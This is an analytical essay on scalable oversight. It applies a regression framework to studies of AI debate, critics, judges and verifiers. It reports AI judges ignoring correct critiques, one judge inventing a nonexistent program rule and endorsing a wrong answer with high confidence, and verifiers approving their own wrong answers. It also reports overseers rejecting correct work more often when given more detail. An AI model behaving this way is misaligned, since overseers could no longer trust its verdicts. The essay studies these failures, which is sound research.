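A debate puts two layers of oversight, a critic and a judge, over the answering model. For each answer, a company could record the answering model's confidence (b), the judge's verdict before reading any argument (j₀), the critic's stance (c), and the judge's final verdict (j₁).

### One coefficient for each layer

Code each verdict as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". The layered regression is

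logit P(y = 1) = α + β₁ logit(b) + β₂j₀ + β₃c + β₄j₁.

A coefficient's meaning depends on what else is in the regression, so the analyst should add the layers one at a time:

| Predictors of y | New coefficient | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| b, j₀ | β₂ | Whether the judge knows anything that the model's confidence lacks |
| b, j₀, c | β₃ | Whether the critic adds information to the model and the judge |
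| b, j₀, c, j₁ | β₄ | Whether the judge's reading of the argument adds anything to the critic's stance |

The log-likelihood gains from the three steps add up to the gain from the whole oversight layer.

β₃ changes its meaning at the last step. Before j₁ enters, it measures what the critic contributes. Once j₁ is in the regression, it measures what the judge failed to use. A judge who always copies the critic makes j₁ identical to c, and the regression can't estimate both.

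To see what β₄ measures, suppose the critic objects to 100 answers, 60 of which are wrong. The judge upholds 70 of the objections, and 55 of those 70 answers (79%) are wrong, compared with 5 of the 30 (17%) whose objections it dismisses. The judge can tell good objections from bad ones, so β₄ is positive. If the judge upholds objections at random, 60% of the answers are wrong in both groups and β₄ is zero. The company could then replace the final verdict with a formula that uses b, j₀ and c.

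*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a similar condition for debate between two models. Debate can help if I(y; M | X₀) > 0, where M is the messages and X₀ is the models' initial answers. This condition is easier to satisfy than β₃ > 0 in the regression with b, because an initial answer contains less information than an answer with a confidence attached.

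Most experiments leave out the answering model's confidence (b). They can still show that a critic helps a judge, but the critic may only be providing information that the judge could have gotten from b.

### Debate on code and logic

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judges. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found that on tasks where judges could see everything, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

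Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Their judges could also see everything. The stronger model both wrote the answer and acted as the critic, and the critic was free to agree with the answer.

They scored verdicts by macro-F1. The F1 score for one class, such as wrong answers, is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

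where TP counts the wrong answers that the judge calls wrong, FP the correct answers that the judge calls wrong, and FN the wrong answers that the judge calls correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for correct answers. One judge was right on 78% of the programming answers when it worked alone, but it caught only about a third of the wrong ones. Its F1 was 0.86 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 was 0.66.

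The table gives gains in points of macro-F1. The critics' scores and most of the judges' scores come from the published error rates.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Judge alone | Critic | Gain from one critique | Gain from full debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.90 | 17.7 | 14.0 |
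| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 2.3 | −0.2 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the full-debate gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. Debate therefore improved on consultancy by about 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

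Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges' scores did not change significantly in the three successful pairings, and 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same. A company could ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate.

The simpler instructions also raised the first judge's solo score from 0.66 to 0.75, although the judge received no new information. This gain exceeds the 7.3 points that remained for debate. A company that compares a carefully instructed debate with a badly instructed judge may credit the critic with an improvement that the company could have gotten by rewriting the judge's prompt.

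Upgrading the judge had a similar effect. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the score without a critic rose to 0.80 and the gain from full debate fell to 3.3 points. Using the simpler instructions as well reduced the gain to 1.9 points, which was no longer significant. The debate score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 for both judges and both sets of instructions.

A bad answer key can reverse the result. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on different programming problems, judges seemed to endorse 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faults in the problems. An AI-assisted review flagged 646 of the 1,140 problems, including some whose tests contradicted the instructions, so judges could endorse a valid solution and still be marked wrong.

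None of these comparisons controls for the answering model's confidence. This matters a great deal because the critic was another instance of the answering model, so its objections may repeat doubts that the model would have expressed as a low b. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate on the two programming pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it. But their judge ruled on each consultant's answer separately, so the test did not use agreement between the two answers as a measure of confidence. The experiment shows that a stronger model's critique can help a weaker judge, but not that the critique adds anything to what the stronger model could report about its own answer.

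### Does the critic have to be better than the judge?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. They acknowledge that five pairings are enough to suggest this rule but not to establish it.

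The first condition is too strong as a statement about information. A less accurate source can add information, as Ines did, provided it catches some errors that the better source misses. The gpt-oss pairing shows how much a less accurate critic could add. Working alone, the judge endorsed wrong answers on 13.0% of problems and rejected correct ones on 3.7%, for a total error rate of 16.7%. The critic was wrong on 20.3% of problems, but it objected to 47% of the wrong answers and only 4% of the correct ones.

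Suppose the critic's mistakes were independent of the judge's, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. If the company rejected every answer that either of them rejected, the critic would fix errors on 6.1% of problems and introduce new ones on 2.8%, lowering the error rate from 16.7% to 13.5%. The critic's mistakes probably overlap with the judge's, so the possible reduction was smaller, but not necessarily zero.

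With one critique, the actual error rate was 18.0%. Either the critic caught only errors that the judge had already caught, or it caught others and the judge ignored the critique. The coefficient β₃ would distinguish these explanations, but estimating it requires the verdicts on each item, and the published totals do not include how often the critic and judge were wrong on the same item.

At least once, the judge ignored good information. A program printed the wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic identified that case. The judge then wrote a table that included a nonexistent special rule for zero in the program, and endorsed the answer with a confidence of 0.99. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus look for signs of independent checking in a sample of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% with one. No person verified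 these labels, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The critic's accuracy predicts the gain for a simpler reason. If a judge adopts the critic's stance, the verdict is exactly as accurate as the critic, so the gain equals the critic's accuracy minus the judge's own. In the three successful pairings, this gap was 19, 16 and 12 points, and the gains from one critique were 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points.

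The Gemini pairing fits this account closely. On the 120 puzzles, the critic endorsed ten wrong answers and objected to one correct answer. After the debate, the judge endorsed ten wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, which is what would happen if it followed the critic on every puzzle but one. The transcripts suggest that the judge checked the critic's claims, but the checking rarely seems to have changed the result. If so, β₄ is close to zero, and the company could drop the judge and use the critic's stance instead.

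The first condition therefore describes judges who end up agreeing with the critic. A judge who could tell good objections from bad ones would also benefit from a weaker critic, as would a formula that weighted the critic's stance correctly.

Elasky and colleagues also report that every model was better at checking answers than at producing them. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems judged 76–91% of the answers correctly. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because a critic that accepted every answer would be right as often as the answering model and so would also score 60–74%.

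A model that answers questions poorly may still be a good critic. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 88–96% of their critiques. However, the paper treated the stronger model's judgments as correct, so any mistakes that model shared with the critics counted in their favor.

### Human and AI judges before and after a debate

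In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded both j₀ and j₁. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and then answered again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each arguing for one of the statements. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

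The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among judges who questioned a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below 50%, so part of its improvement may be easy to get, since a debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. Another 127 people read a debate before joining a group discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both groups, about 61% were right after the debate, which is clearly better than guessing.

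The judges' confidence contained further information. Among the 28% or so of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy was 75%.

Results for AI judges were mixed:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
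| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these judges could already answer correctly without a debate, probably because the answers were in their training data, so a debate could add little and could lead them to switch to a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate helped some of these judges and not others, but their errors came from the instructions, so the results are weak evidence about what a judge can learn from an argument.

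The second verdict may have added information even though accuracy fell. Claude Sonnet 4 may have changed its verdict mainly on questions where its first answer was unreliable, even if the new answer was usually worse. A changed verdict would then be a useful warning, which a regression of y on j₀ and j₁ would detect. The test Carro and colleagues used detects only changes in accuracy.

The study does not control for b, because the researchers assigned each debater a side and the model never gave its own answer. Judges weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 were right 85–93% of the time before reading anything, so the debating model would probably have easily beaten the human judges' 57.6% if asked directly. The human result shows that people can learn from a debate, but not whether their verdicts would add anything to the model's own answer.

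*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people did better with debate than with consultancy when judging claims about COVID-19. The difference was largest among judges who began with low confidence, who were right 76.7% of the time after a debate and 56.4% after a consultancy. Judges with strong initial confidence were right 70.7% of the time after a debate and 63.4% after a consultancy. These comparisons have the same limitation, because they measure what people gained from the debaters and not what people could add to the debaters.

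Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, the share of correct panels fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies that held a minority view often gave it up, and in panels that did not have to agree, they gave up correct views somewhat more often than wrong ones (25.8% vs. 17.7%). Panels of human judges did best when they voted without discussion and the researchers weighted each vote by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Separate verdicts also let an analyst give each one its own coefficient.

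### A verifier tested against the model's own confidence

A critic that returns only a verdict or a probability is often called a verifier. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) comes closest to the test that the layered regression requires. GPT-4o-mini turned 800 questions into database queries, and Richardson counted a query as correct if it returned the same result as a human-written one. By that measure, 45% of the queries were correct.

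To measure b, he generated eight queries for each question and recorded how many were identical to the most common one. This measure, called self-consistency, had an AUC of 0.675, where 0.5 is chance. The probability that the model gave to its own query did about as well, at 0.669. Verifiers that read the question and the query did better:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as verifier | 0.724 |
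| GPT-4o as verifier | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as verifier | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

Richardson then combined self-consistency with a verifier in a logistic regression and scored it on held-out questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the combination beat self-consistency alone by 0.059 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.087). The verifier therefore added information beyond b, even though the same model had written the queries. Since it had no new evidence, it must have extracted usable information that the model had not extracted on its first attempt.

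With GPT-4o as the verifier, the combination scored 0.754, slightly below GPT-4o alone. Richardson concludes that self-consistency contributes little once a strong verifier is available. On this result, the verifier's score nearly encompasses the model's confidence, so the company could rely on the verifier's score alone. But a well-fitted combination should not do noticeably worse than one of its inputs, so some of the shortfall may come from how the two scores entered the regression.

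Eight runs give only a noisy measure of confidence, which makes any verifier look better by comparison, but more runs might not remove much of the gain. GPT-4o's advantage over self-consistency was larger on simple queries (0.117) than on complicated ones (0.073), because on simple queries the model often made the same mistake every time, and more runs would only repeat it.

The choice of b also affects how valuable a verifier seems. When Richardson asked GPT-4o-mini to review and revise its queries and then state a confidence, it reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 99% of them, although only 47% were correct. These confidences had an AUC of 0.637. A verifier tested against these confidences would have seemed more valuable than one tested against self-consistency.

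A company with enough past outcomes may be able to use a cheaper classifier instead. Richardson trained a simple one on 6,400 labeled queries, using self-consistency, the model's probability and a numerical summary of the text. Without asking a language model for a verdict, it reached an AUC of 0.768 on familiar databases, almost the same as GPT-4o. On new databases it fell to 0.661, compared with 0.710 for GPT-4o averaged the same way. So the verifier's advantage over simpler signals may be largest where the company has no records to learn from.

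*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured both self-checks and confidence scores but did not combine them. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions and then judged their own answers. On a science test, one model's self-check had an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a confidence score based on the average log-probability of the words in its answer. The results were much less consistent on questions about common misconceptions, where a confidence score based on total log-probability often did better than the self-check.

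These comparisons show which signal ranks answers better, but not what the self-check would add to the confidence score. In one of the worst results, TinyLlama's self-check had an AUC of 0.363 on the misconception questions, against 0.562 for its average-based confidence. An AUC well below 0.5 means the model tended to approve its wrong answers more readily than its correct ones. Reversing its verdicts would give an AUC of 0.637, so the self-check might still add information in a regression, with a substantial negative weight.

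### Models that accept their own mistakes

Self-checks did worse on medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then verified the answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues tested whether verifiers were more lenient towards their own wrong answers than towards other models'. They gave every verifier the wrong answers from all six models without saying which model had produced them. Their regression controlled for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's mistakes were. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, the lowest ratio would mean that it accepted 78% of its own, and the highest 93%.

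This regression does not include the answering model's confidence in each answer. That confidence could explain the whole effect, because a model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence will probably approve it later. The verdict would then add nothing to b. The odds ratios also describe only wrong answers. If a verifier favors its own correct answers just as much, its verdicts may still separate right from wrong, although the company would need to give its approvals less weight. The results are a good reason to try a different model as the verifier, but they do not measure how much either verifier would add to b.

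Asking a model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer did not help much. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the second answer repeated it or was compatible with it.

A more specific check worked better. When the new answer differed from the accepted one, the researchers asked a fresh copy of the model about the visual detail that separated the two, without revealing either answer. This check revoked 23.9% of the mistaken approvals and 12.1% of the correct ones. The published counts imply that about 73% of the answers that lost approval were wrong, compared with 54% of those the verifier still accepted. So the check added information beyond the verifier's first verdict. But it ran only when the model had given two different answers, which is a sign of low confidence, so a regression with b might attribute some of the gain to self-consistency.

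Mistaken approvals do more damage when the model uses them as feedback. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong and still approved at the end, and only 1.5–5.9% became correct.

### Readiness to reject and ability to discriminate

A critic can catch more errors simply by rejecting more answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separated this from real skill with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the overseer distinguishes wrong work from correct work, and the criterion measures how readily it rejects work of either kind. If H is the share of wrong answers rejected, F the share of correct answers rejected and z the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

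d′ = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A lower criterion means that the overseer is quicker to reject.

Five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation came with an account of how the assistant had checked it, and the researchers varied only this account. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but they rejected correct recommendations more often when the account was more detailed. For the most affected overseer, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. It barely changed for the two Anthropic models.

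Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change in the criterion. But almost every error was already being caught, so it is hard to tell from the data whether sensitivity changed too. Either way, the verdicts became much less informative. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and the overseer rejects all of them. Its verdicts provide 0.051 nats of information per item if it also rejects 58% of the correct recommendations, but only 0.004 nats if it rejects 96% of them. An evaluation that counted only the errors caught would score both cases the same.

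The overseers saw customer reviews without the restaurants' names, and they cited this problem in about 60% of the false rejections. Adding the names removed that complaint and cut false rejections sharply, but the affected overseers still rejected some correct recommendations, more often when the account was longer.

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern in six AI checkers. When they reviewed more steps of a plan at once, they caught more errors but also rejected far more correct work. All six were best at distinguishing correct work from errors when they reviewed only one or two steps.

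Neither of these last two studies controls for an answering model's confidence, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The studies can show whether an overseer separates correct work from flawed work, but a real model might have given its own mistakes a low b, and an overseer who caught only those mistakes would add no information beyond b.
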